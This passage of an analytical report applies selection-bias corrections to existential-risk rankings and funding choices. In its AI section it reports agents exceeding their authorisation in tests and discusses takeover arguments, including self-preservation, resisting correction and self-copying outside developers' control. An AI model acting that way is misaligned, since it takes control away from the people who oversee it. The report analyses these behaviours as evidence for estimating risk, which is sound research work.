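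| σ = 1 for AI | 0.32% (1.2%) | 0.18% (0.7%) | 0.06% (0.1%) | AI | AI |
| σ = 2 for AI | 0.04% (0.3%) | 0.18% (0.7%) | 0.06% (0.1%) | Pandemics | Pandemics |
| Prior centred on 1 in 100 | 2.0% (7.1%) | 1.8% (5.5%) | 0.16% (0.3%) | AI | AI |
| Prior centred on 1 in a million | 0.003% (0.02%) | 0.02% (0.07%) | 0.03% (0.04%) | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
| Prior spread τ = 1.5 | 0.32% (2.9%) | 0.56% (2.8%) | 0.08% (0.1%) | Pandemics | AI |

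When all the threats share a prior, equal error spreads don't change Ord's order, so anyone who accepts his factor of three for every threat has no reason to reorder his list. The AI estimate drops below the one for pandemics only when its error spread exceeds about 1.2 if they are ranked by the median, or 1.3 if ranked by the mean. The forecasters' errors discussed earlier suggest a spread of about 2 for one person's AI estimate and 1 to 1.5 for the median of a large group. Ord's figure is one person's estimate, so on that evidence AI would no longer rank first under this prior.

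Changing the centre of the prior can reverse that result. With a centre of 1 in 100, AI returns to first place because the prior pulls its estimate, the most uncertain of the three, toward a fairly high number. AI ranks first by the median when the centre is above roughly 0.6%, and by the mean when it is above about 1 in 1,500. With a centre of 1 in a million, AI ranks last by both measures.

With a wider prior (τ = 1.5), however, very dangerous threats are more common, so the estimate for AI is more likely to be right. AI then has the lower median of the two technological threats but a slightly higher mean, because more of its distribution lies near 100%.

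### How uncertain AI must be to fall behind nuclear war

titotal's suggestion that nuclear war could overtake AI on Ord's own figures depends on how much less certain the AI estimate is. The worked example makes it possible to calculate this. On the log scale, Ord's AI estimate is three orders of magnitude above the centre of the prior, and his nuclear estimate is one order above it. The correction keeps 0.8 of the distance for nuclear war, so the two medians are equal when:

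w × 3 = 0.8 × 1

This gives w = 0.267. With τ = 1, σ = √(1/w − 1) ≈ 1.7. If the AI estimate is more uncertain than that, nuclear war has the higher corrected median. A σ of 1.7 is not extreme, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament had the same spread.

The means have no such crossing point. As σ grows, w approaches zero and the corrected distribution for AI approaches the prior. The prior's mean is about 0.14%, and the corrected mean for nuclear war is about 0.11%, so AI would remain slightly ahead even if its estimate were worthless.

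So uncertainty can cut AI's lead, but it cannot push AI's estimated risk below that of the average threat in the prior. Ranking AI below nuclear war by the mean also requires believing that a typical candidate threat is much less dangerous than nuclear war. With the AI error spread at 1.5, the prior's centre would have to be below about 1 in 250,000. If the AI estimate carried no information, a centre below about 1 in 14,000 would be enough, which is not far from the 1 in 10,000 in the example. Someone who demotes AI "because it is uncertain" is therefore also assuming something about what unstudied threats are usually like, and should state that assumption.

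### Repeating the comparison with the tournament's forecasts

The tournament's medians are for human extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome than Ord's, so only the order of the risks can be compared. The table applies the original prior and error spreads to these medians, again with means in brackets.

| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on each threat, uncorrected | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
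| Experts, corrected | 0.06% (0.35%) | 0.10% (0.37%) | 0.25% (0.42%) |
| Superforecasters, uncorrected | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Superforecasters, corrected | 0.03% (0.19%) | 0.01% (0.04%) | 0.05% (0.08%) |

The correction reverses the experts' ranking, but the three means are so close that they are effectively tied. For the superforecasters, nuclear war has the highest median and AI the highest mean. Their estimate for pandemics does not change because it is exactly at the centre of the prior.

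Group medians contain less individual error than Ord's estimates, so an error spread of 1 for AI might be fairer. With that spread, the experts' AI figure becomes 0.17%, with a mean of 0.65%, and AI again ranks first by the mean. The superforecasters' AI figure becomes 0.06%, with a mean of 0.23%, and AI ranks first by both averages.

The experts' row is also weak because different specialists rated each threat, and each group may rate its own subject highly. When the Forecasting Research Institute pooled all its experts into one group, biological risk ranked lowest of the three.

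### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Data on past events constrain how often natural hazards strike. *Global catastrophic risk* reports an estimate of about one in a million for the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause human extinction before 2100. 80,000 Hours' interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* lists an estimate from his book that a supervolcano is 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century. If the same ratio held for existential catastrophe, the figure for supervolcanoes would be about 1 in 10,000.

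Natural hazards need their own prior. *Global catastrophic risk* also reports that humanity's long survival makes a total natural extinction risk above 1 in 14,000 per year very unlikely, and that the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. Over a century, those limits are about 0.7% and 0.1%. Suppose the prior for a single natural hazard is centred on 1 in 100,000 per century, with a spread of one order of magnitude. Five such hazards would have a combined average risk of about 0.07% per century, which is below both limits.

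With the error spread of 0.63 from the earlier asteroid example, the corrected median for asteroids is about 2 in a million and the mean is about 4 in a million. For supervolcanoes, an error spread of 1 gives a median of about 3 in 100,000 and a mean of about 12 in 100,000. Both risks remain far below the risk from nuclear war, whose corrected median is 20 times the supervolcano median.

Threats with well-grounded estimates therefore do not rank highest merely because their errors are small. In the example, nuclear war ranks close to AI only because its estimate starts at 1 in 1,000 and is assumed to be fairly reliable.

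Supervolcanoes have a larger error spread than asteroids here because the geological record is much better evidence of when eruptions happened than of what one would do to a modern civilisation. An eruption could cool the planet and ruin harvests, but whether society could recover would depend on food stocks, trade and politics.

### Evidence about each threat

The error spread for a threat should reflect what people know about it. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers wherever good historical data existed. Its main example is natural pandemics. The historical record suggests about a 20% chance that one will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The two groups gave lower estimates, about 4% and 8%, which the article considers reasonable given modern medicine. They diverged on nuclear war,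 engineered pandemics and AI, where the worst outcomes have never happened.

#### Nuclear war

For nuclear war, superforecasters and experts agreed most closely about the early stages. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 4%, and experts put it at 4.5%, though only four experts answered. The two groups disagreed more about mass death by 2100, and most about extinction.

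The historical record provides little evidence about the later stages. Some forecasters applied the rule of three, which sets a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the annual risk of an event that has not occurred in n years. For the 77 years from 1945 to the tournament, the limit is 3.9% per year. An annual risk that high would make a nuclear catastrophe almost certain within a century, so the absence of one so far rules out very little.

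Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis provide more information, but forecasters had to judge how close each one came to war, and governments may still be hiding others. Forecasters who put more weight on the Cold War near misses tended to give higher estimates.

The effects of nuclear winter are even harder to estimate. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause crops to fail across much of the world. Modellers use volcanic eruptions as a partial guide, but volcanic material may not behave like soot from cities. The results also depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in which season. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Several forecasters also noted that many researchers in this field have campaigned for arms control, although frightening results may be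 why they began campaigning.

Estimating the risk of extinction also requires judging whether anyone would survive. A war between great powers would mainly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote islands or in the Arctic would be unlikely targets. Better climate models could therefore considerably narrow the estimate of deaths from famine without settling whether a few thousand people would survive. To estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, the analyst must also judge whether the survivors could rebuild.

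An error spread of 0.5 for nuclear war is therefore probably too small. If the outbreak of war contributed 0.4 and its consequences 0.8, the total would be about 0.9. Ord's nuclear estimate would then have a corrected median of 0.04%, less than half the AI median. Nuclear war would have the higher median only if the AI error spread exceeded 2.1. The corrected nuclear estimate was higher in the original example largely because a spread of 0.5 reflects an optimistic view of how well anyone understands the consequences of nuclear war.

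*The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) attributes an increase in the risk of nuclear war to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. If Ord's estimate of that risk tripled (an arbitrary figure) and the error spread stayed the same, the corrected median would be about 0.15%, close to the corrected median for pandemics.

#### Engineered pandemics

The disagreement about engineered pathogens also widens with severity. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity, and the experts gave about 10%. Those estimates differ by less than a factor of three, while the two groups' estimates for extinction differ by a factor of a hundred.

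AI may be raising the earlier numbers. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarises a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. Their median estimate was 1.5% if AI systems reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test.

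If the full fivefold increase also applied to existential catastrophe, Ord's 3.3% would become about 17%, and the corrected median would rise from 0.18% to about 0.4%. These figures are closer to upper bounds than forecasts, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills only about one person in 80,000. A tool that helps more people cause such an outbreak might be of little help to someone trying to build a pathogen that kills everyone. Ord may also have allowed for easier access to biotechnology in his original figure.

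Laboratory trials could measure part of the risk from engineered pandemics. Researchers can randomly assign novices to work with or without a language model and compare how many complete the steps needed to handle or produce a virus. A large difference would mean that more people could attempt an attack, and no difference would be reassuring about the models tested. The trials would not measure how lethal and transmissible an engineered virus could be, how well countries would contain it, or whether isolated groups would escape it. They would reduce uncertainty about the first stage of the estimate, but most of the hundredfold disagreement is about the last stage.

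Laboratory work also cannot answer the question of motive. Many tournament forecasters doubted that states would want a weapon they could not aim. Others thought it might appeal to a group that wanted to kill everyone, or to a country that wanted a deterrent but had no nuclear weapons.

#### AI

Evidence about AI has accumulated fastest on capabilities, which help predict when powerful systems will arrive. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner cited a Metaculus median forecast of 2032 for transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They add that some prominent people think AGI has already arrived, though its transformative economic effects have not.

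Knowing when powerful AI will arrive would remove only part of the uncertainty. In the tournament's follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the median extinction estimates roughly three- to fourfold. If timing therefore contributes about 0.6 orders of magnitude to a total error spread of 1.5, removing that contribution would leave a spread of √(1.5² − 0.6²), or about 1.4.

The remaining stages concern whether people would lose control of such systems and what would follow. Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to expect AI to take over important decisions. Competition pushes companies and armies to remove slow human decision makers, and current training methods reward systems for achieving goals by any means available. They argue that almost any open-ended goal would give a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, and that developers would have only one chance to get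 its goals right before it took control. These arguments describe a specific route to catastrophe, which is missing for most items on a long list of speculative threats. But they are not measurements, and a mistake in one of them could mislead everyone it persuades.

Experiments and incidents, such as the hacking and scheming that Jack_S mentioned, can test some of the steps. When an agent breaks its instructions during a test, or exceeds what its operators authorised, that is direct evidence that training does not reliably produce obedience. It also shows that the worry applies to systems people are actually building.

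Such findings should raise an estimate more the more surprising they would be if the risk were low. In the worked example, the corrected distribution for AI gives a true probability near 0.1% about 22 times as much weight as one near 10%. Suppose researchers would have a 90% chance of seeing agents exceed their authority if the true risk were 10%, and a 60% chance if it were 0.1%, because imperfect training would produce some disobedience either way. Seeing agents do this would cut the ratio from 22 to about 15. Eight independent findings of that strength would be needed to make the two values equally plausible, and several incidents with similar models are not independent.

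Much stronger evidence would be an agent that resisted every attempt to correct it, or one that kept copies of itself running outside its developers' control for months. Either would be far more surprising if the risk were low. Conversely, the estimate should fall if developers could show that a control method kept working as systems grew more capable than the people supervising them. None of these findings would directly show whether a loss of control would be permanent, or whether anyone would survive it. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that forecasters may have rated AI highest for extinction because, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

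### Whether AI's lead is an effect of uncertainty

A reader who thinks AI's lead comes largely from uncertainty can cite most of these calculations. AI has both the highest estimate and the largest error spread, which is the pattern that selection among noisy estimates produces. In the original example, a modest correction reduces AI's hundredfold lead over nuclear war to almost nothing, as measured by the median. The observations so far mostly concern what AI systems can do, and the stages between serious harm and existential catastrophe are the least tested.

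The opposing view is that a prior centred on 1 in 10,000 is reasonable for a threat known only by a name and a number, but people know a good deal about AI. *The Extinction Tournament* reasons in roughly this way. The blog post lowers its estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to only between 20% and 25% in response to the tournament's much lower figures. It draws on the account of the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who reported that many fellow participants regarded recent AI progress as hype and that the experts he met seemed to know no more about AI risk than he did. Hearing the arguments behind the numbers reduced the need the blogger felt to defer to them.

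That attitude is dangerous because people usually find the arguments against their own position weak. But the superforecasters' later record on AI progress gives the attitude some support. The experts had thought AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had. That result is evidence about the pace of progress, however, and the blog's author thought the main dispute was over what would happen after AGI arrived.

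The two views differ less about the order of the threats than they appear to. AI would return to first place by the median if its prior were centred on about 1 in 3,000 and the priors for the other threats stayed at 1 in 10,000. By the mean, a centre of about 1 in 6,400 would be enough. A reader would therefore rank AI first if they thought that the specific evidence makes it about three times as dangerous as a typical candidate, and that no similar evidence raises the prior for pandemics. The arguments about competition and training, and the observed behaviour of AI systems, can plausibly support a difference of that size.

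They support the original 10% far less well. With the prior centred on 1 in 10,000, a corrected median of even 5% would require an AI error spread of about 0.33, which means a typical error of a factor of about two. With the error spread at 1.5, the prior for AI would have to be centred on nearly 4% for the corrected median to reach 5%. Someone may have good reasons for such a prior, but Ord's estimate would then add very little to them.

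## Using a corrected ranking to divide money and research effort

The value of spending the next dollar on a threat depends on how much risk it removes, which is the threat's probability multiplied by the share of it that the dollar eliminates. People who compare causes call the ease of eliminating a share of a risk its tractability. A dollar spent on a more tractable threat may therefore remove more risk than one spent on the threat with the highest corrected probability.

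### When a correction changes the best use of money

Suppose threat A has a probability of 3% and threat B has 1%, and another $100 million would eliminate 0.1% of either risk. The table shows the effect of a correction that cuts A's probability tenfold, to 0.3%, and then the effect of assuming the money would eliminate 2% of A's risk instead of 0.1%.

| | Risk removed from A | Risk removed from B | Better use |
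|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 30 in a million | 10 in a million | A |
| A cut tenfold | 3 in a million | 10 in a million | B |
| A cut tenfold, but 20 times as tractable | 60 in a million | 10 in a million | A |

The correction changes the choice only if it cuts A's estimated risk by a larger factor than A's lead in risk removed per dollar. In the first row that lead is threefold, so a tenfold cut changes the choice. If A is 20 times as tractable, its lead before the correction is sixtyfold, and A stays ahead after the same cut.

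Estimates of tractability vary enough for this to matter. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that surveyed researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk per billion dollars. That is a 100-fold range, as large as the difference between Ord's estimates of the risks from AI and nuclear war.

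Projects can also backfire, for example if a safety technique helps developers build dangerous systems sooner. In one of Clatterbuck's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 55% chance that the effect is good. The expected risk reduction is then 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2% of what a successful project achieves, if the harm would be as large as the benefit, and 6.5% if it would be half as large. A funder who counts only the successful case overstates the benefit by a factor of 15 to 50, which is comparable to many of the corrections to the probabilities themselves.

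Tractability may also be lowest when the danger is greatest. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a threat's true probability is 10% (the severe case) and a 95% chance that it is 0.05% (the mild case). A project would eliminate 1% of the risk in the mild case but only 0.2% in the severe case, because the problem is harder then. On average, the project would lower the threat's probability by about 15 in a million. Multiplying the average probability by the average share eliminated gives 53 in a million, more than three times the correct figure. Severe cases supply most of a speculative threat's corrected mean, so a funder needs to ask what the money would achieve in those cases.

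Money also buys less as a field fills up. Suppose each doubling of the spending on a threat removes the same fraction of its original risk. The return on the next dollar is then proportional to probability times tractability, divided by the amount already spent. A funder removes the most risk by making this ratio equal for every threat, which means dividing total spending in proportion to probability times tractability. If tractability is the same for all three of Ord's leading threats, the best division is:

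| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Ord's estimates | 75% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Using the corrected means from the earlier example | 38% | 54% | 8% |

The correction cuts the estimated risk from AI by a factor of 20, but AI's share of the budget only halves, because the estimate for pandemics falls too. Nuclear war's share rises tenfold, although its estimate barely changes. These are shares of total spending by all funders, so a single donor should give to whichever threat's existing funding is furthest below its share.

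### Choosing a project inflates the estimate again

After settling on a threat, a funder usually compares projects and picks the one with the highest estimated effect, which is another selection among noisy estimates. If ten projects are equally good and the errors in their estimated effects have a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the best-looking project will typically seem 6 times as effective as it is. If the threat's own probability is already 35 times too high, as with ten equal threats and a σ of one order of magnitude, the project's estimated benefit is about 200 times too high.

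An inflated probability doesn't change how two projects against the same threat compare, because it raises the estimated benefit of both by the same factor. It can distort a funder's comparison of projects against different threats, or the decision whether to fund any of them. In those cases the funder can correct the probability and the project's estimated effect separately, or correct their product once, but doing both would correct for the same bias twice.

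### Whether the bias justifies spreading money

titotal tested funding several of the top options to avoid relying on one inflated estimate. He used his 30 imaginary charities, with the larger errors of 200 lives per million dollars. As he divided the money among more charities, the overestimate shrank, but so did the number of lives saved.

Calculated from his settings, the top charity appears to save 457 lives per million dollars but saves 91 on average. The top three, funded equally, appear to save 374 and save 75 on average. Splitting the money therefore reduces both the overestimate and the true return by 18%. Because the errors are equally large for every charity, the second and third charities have lower expected returns than the first. A donor who wants a more accurate forecast can correct it without moving any money.

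But the second charity saves about 72 lives per million dollars on average, so once diminishing returns have cut the top charity's return by a fifth, the next dollar does more good at the second. A small donor may never give enough to reach that point, but a government would.

A portfolio can also do better when the donor doesn't know which estimates are less reliable. When titotal made one charity's estimate ten times as uncertain as the rest, without telling the donor which, a small portfolio beat the top charity alone. If that charity's errors have a standard deviation of 2,000, it ranks first about 40% of the time and then saves about 5 lives per million dollars. Backing only the top charity saves about 56 lives on average, and splitting the money between the top two saves about 67. But when titotal varied the errors smoothly across all the charities, from almost nothing up to 200, spreading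 the money again lowered the return.

Selection bias gives only limited support for spreading money across threats. Estimates for AI are less reliable than estimates for asteroids, and a funder can allow for this known difference by shrinking the AI estimates more. The case for a portfolio is stronger within a group of speculative threats, where nobody can tell which estimate is far off.

### Dividing a budget among risks that must all be survived

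Extinction risks also differ from charities because surviving a pandemic is of little use if a nuclear war then kills everyone, whereas saving lives through one charity is worthwhile even if another fails. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a budget among such risks and tested whether people divide it that way.

Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving risk i with no new spending, aᵢ the increase in that chance if the whole budget went to it, and vᵢ the share of the budget it receives. The risks are independent, and each dollar spent on a given risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. The aim is to maximise the product of all the terms (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ).

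1. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, ln(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ).
2. The gain in that sum from a little more money for risk i is aᵢ/(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ). Writing cᵢ for the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, this equals 1/(cᵢ + vᵢ).
3. If two funded risks had different gains, moving money to the one with the higher gain would help. At the best division, cᵢ + vᵢ therefore has the same value L for every funded risk.
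4. Each funded risk receives L − cᵢ, and any risk whose ratio is L or more receives nothing. With k funded risks, the shares add up to one when L = (1 + the sum of their ratios)/k.

Elga and colleagues call the ratio cᵢ "complacency". A low value means that survival is unlikely, that money helps a lot, or both. In this invented example, the first two risks share the money:

| Risk | Chance of survival, s | Gain from the whole budget, a | Ratio c | Best share |
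|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | 65% |
| 2 | 40% | 50 points | 0.8 | 35% |
| 3 | 90% | 5 points | 18 | None |

Money is more effective against risk 2, but risk 1 gets more of it because surviving risk 1 is less likely. With this division, the chance of surviving all three risks is 23.8%, compared with 17.3% if the money were split equally and 16.2% if it all went to risk 2.

The researchers gave Americans recruited online six problems of this kind, each of which involved dividing an imaginary $100 million among three disasters. In the first experiment, the 783 people who passed an attention check spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 to 1.10, they averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best divisions. They generally gave more to risks that money could reduce, but responded too little to the chance of survival.

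Elga and colleagues then tried to make the problem easier. One new group saw the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. Another also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which did almost all of the arithmetic for them. Neither group did better, and 59% of those shown the factor failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. The researchers suggest showing decision makers complete budgets, each with its estimated effect on total risk, so they don't have to combine the risks in their heads.

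The participants were members of the public, and the researchers would like to see the experiment repeated with policymakers. Outside the laboratory, spreading money evenly may be a sensible response to numbers that people distrust, but these problems supplied exact probabilities, so distrust could not justify it here.

The need to survive every risk matters less for the threats on published lists than it did in the experiment, because the chance of surviving each one is close to 100%. Suppose the whole budget could lower the risk from AI by 1 percentage point or the risk from pandemics by half a point. With Ord's estimates, the chance of survival divided by the possible reduction is about 90 for AI and 193 for pandemics. The rule would fund pandemics only after AI's ratio plus its share of the budget reached 193, but giving AI everything raises that sum only from 90 to 91. Any reason to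 divide the money therefore has to come from diminishing returns.

A downward correction therefore affects the rule mainly through tractability. Cutting the probability for AI from 10% to 0.5% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99.5%, which alone increases the ratio by only about a tenth. But if a project eliminates a fixed share of the risk, the correction also divides a by 20, and the ratio rises about 22-fold.

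### Paying for better estimates

A funder can also spend money on finding out which option is best. titotal illustrates this with a country that has $100 million to give to one of 30 charities. It can evaluate them itself, with errors of 200 lives per million dollars, or hire contractors who would reduce the errors to 50. In his simulations, the top charity typically saves 85 lives per million dollars with the poor estimates and 181 with the good ones. The country should pay the contractors up to the amount x at which:

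(100 − x) × 181 = 100 × 85

This gives x = 53, so better estimates are worth more than half the budget. titotal used the median result, and using the average gives exactly half. He does not recommend spending that much in practice. The example assumes money can reduce the errors fourfold, which it may not do for existential risks if researchers share the same mistakes.

The value of research depends on whether the result could change a decision. Suppose a grounded threat is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.3% or 0.9%, for an average of 0.6%. A speculative threat has a 10% chance of having a true probability of 5% and a 90% chance of having one of 0.05%, for an average of 0.545%. A dollar eliminates the same share of either risk. Without research, the funder should spend the money on reducing the grounded threat.

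- If research reveals the truth about the speculative threat, the funder switches to it in the one case in ten when it is dangerous. The average probability of the threat that gets the money rises from 0.6% to 1.04%, so the research is worth up to 42% of the budget.
- If research reveals the truth about the grounded threat, the funder switches away from it when it turns out to be at 0.3%. The average rises to 0.72%, and the research is worth up to 17%.

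A poor estimate can therefore be a reason to study a speculative threat first, as well as a reason not to give it most of the money yet. So poor estimates alone don't justify ignoring speculative threats. But this argument depends on research being able to tell the dangerous case from the harmless one, which may not be possible for extinction.

Partial evidence still has some value. Suppose a study looks for a warning sign that would appear 90% of the time if the speculative threat were dangerous and 60% if it were not. Finding the sign would raise the threat's average probability from 0.545% to 0.76%, enough to change the decision, so the study would be worth up to 14% of the budget. If the grounded threat had been at 2%, the same study would have been worth nothing, because neither result would have changed the decision. Research is therefore most useful when it could change the order of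 threats near the top of a corrected ranking. In most versions of the worked example, those threats are AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

### High total risk and the value of the future

People often defend spending on existential risk by pointing to the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that high risk estimates can weaken this argument. If humanity is likely to destroy itself in a later century anyway, preventing a catastrophe in this one does less good.

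His simplest model, which builds on work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century the same value v and the same risk r. The value of the world, averaged over how long humanity might last, is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of 4 centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

The value of surviving the present century is v/r. An action that eliminates a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is f × r × v/r. The risk cancels out, leaving f × v. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2%, and neither can be worth more than one century. But a cut of a fixed size, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundred times as much when the total risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

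The same reasoning applies to one threat among several. An action that eliminates a fraction f of that threat is worth f × v multiplied by the threat's share of the total risk. If the total includes only the threats in the worked example, AI makes up 75% of it on Ord's estimates and 38% on the corrected means. A project that eliminates 1% of the risk from AI loses only about half its value, although the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe falls twentyfold. A correction that lowers every threat by the same factor, now and in later centuries, would not change the project's value.

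Thorstad tests whether other assumptions can save the argument that high risk makes reducing risk more valuable. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but a high estimate of risk then lowers that value by a larger factor. When value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%.

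The assumption that helps pessimists most, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, is that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards. In his formula, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 200 centuries if the dangerous period ends after this one, but only about 3 if it lasts for 20 centuries. He thinks the hypothesis is probably false. People who accept it expect humanity to learn to manage its new technologies, which would have to happen quickly and last for a very long time.

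Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, found a similar dependence. Clatterbuck describes a model by her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán in which the future is worth 110 million times as much if we are in a time of perils and value grows rapidly as it is if risk and value stay constant. Even a very large correction to one threat's probability hardly matters next to a factor of that size. A funder who justifies grants by the value of the distant future is therefore relying mostly on assumptions about later centuries, which no one can test by improving a ranking of present threats.

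### What funders and advisers do

GiveWell makes the best-documented correction, though for a health programme rather than an existential risk. A trial in Kenya suggested that treating children for parasitic worms raised their later incomes by about 10%. Before seeing the trial, GiveWell thought an effect of about 1% was plausible. Its best guess is now about 1.4%, so it multiplies the trial's result by 0.13.

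These figures imply a shrinkage weight of (1.4 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.04, which is the weight an analyst would use if the error spread were almost five times the spread of the prior. GiveWell calls its reasoning informal, so it may not have chosen either spread explicitly, but a cut this large fits Karnofsky's argument for strong priors. titotal asks how much to discount an estimate with no trials behind it, if one based on a single trial loses seven-eighths of its value. The factor of 0.13 cannot be applied directly to other estimates, because it depends on a prior for the effects of deworming.

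Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses worldview diversification. It divides its money among several sets of moral and factual beliefs that it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the cause that ranks highest under one of them. Its leader, Alexander Berger, commented on titotal's introduction to the optimizer's curse that the problem affects his organisation too and is one of many reasons he finds this approach attractive. Diversification limits how much money a cause can gain from an inflated estimate, but it does not correct the estimate, so the most overestimated threat could still receive too much of the existential-risk budget.

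Clatterbuck describes a Rethink Priorities analysis by Laura Duffy that directly compares existential risk projects with other causes, counting benefits only over the next 120 to 180 years. In this analysis, projects that remove less than 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars are roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Projects that remove much more are 10 to 50 times more cost-effective. On these figures, a tenfold correction could lower a project's estimate from 10 basis points per billion dollars to 1, which would make it about as cost-effective as mosquito nets instead of far more so.

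80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily extra work could solve them, and puts AI first. If the errors in these three judgements were independent and each had a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the error in their product would have a standard deviation of about 0.87 orders of magnitude. The top-ranked of ten equally pressing problems would then typically look 22 times as pressing as it is.

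titotal looked for evaluators of existential risk who mark down extreme estimates because the evidence is weak, and found none. He also found no discussion of the curse in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model. Some forecasters may lower their numbers privately, but a reader cannot check a correction that nobody has written down.

Good data on spending would show how neglected each threat is, but the published figures are hard to compare. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2023 United States budget request of $88.2 billion over five years for biological threats, and $20 million in 2023 National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research. Neither figure is a total, because the biological figure is only a request and the AI figure covers a single programme. For nuclear risk, the paper gives only the likely cost of the extra measures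 it recommends, at most $10 billion over a decade. None of these figures includes what AI companies spend on safety.

### Priorities that survive a large correction

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution, and define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people.

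1. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. This gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. They judge that a set of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion over ten years would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
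4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, and with a discount of 7% per year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

On assumptions they find more realistic, the measures lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points and the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The next table shows how much of the benefit remains if a correction divides all the probabilities by the same factor and the measures still eliminate the same share of the risk.

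| Cut in the probabilities | Benefit, cautious assumptions | Benefit, more realistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Tenfold | $65 billion | $800 billion |
| Fiftyfold | $13 billion | $160 billion |

At a cost of $400 billion, the cautious case fails if the estimate is cut by more than 1.6-fold, and the other case fails if it is cut by about 20-fold. An argument based only on deaths in global catastrophes therefore fails under at least one of the corrections in this report. The 0.1-point reduction is also a judgement about a chosen set of projects, so it may include the second round of inflation.

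However, about $300 billion of the cost is for pandemic measures, which Shulman and Thornley defend without any forecast of extinction. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so this means preventing a fifth of them, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable. That frequency rests on very few cases, but correcting the estimate for human extinction does not affect it. The case for better vaccines, protective equipment and early detection therefore holds even after titotal's 50,000-fold cut.

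The case for preventing nuclear war also depends little on the chance of extinction, because a war could kill billions and still leave survivors. On the cautious values above, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the chance of full-scale war is 5% per century, the money would have to remove 0.3% of the decade's risk of war. If that estimate were cut tenfold, it would have to remove 3%. Experts disagree about which policies would achieve this, so how much the risk can be reduced may be more uncertain than how large it is.

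Whether spending on AI risk is justified depends on the size of the correction. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for safety research and governance. At Ord's estimate of 10% per century, that spending would need to eliminate about 0.15% of the risk to be worthwhile. At the corrected mean of 0.5%, it would need to eliminate about 3%, which is demanding but not absurd. If the correction were a thousandfold, eliminating the whole risk for a decade would be worth only about $6.5 billion, or $12 billion if the catastrophe killed everyone. The case for AI safety work would then have to rest on preventing smaller harms, such as fraud, cyberattacks and systems that exceed their instructions, and on research that could show whether the correction was right.

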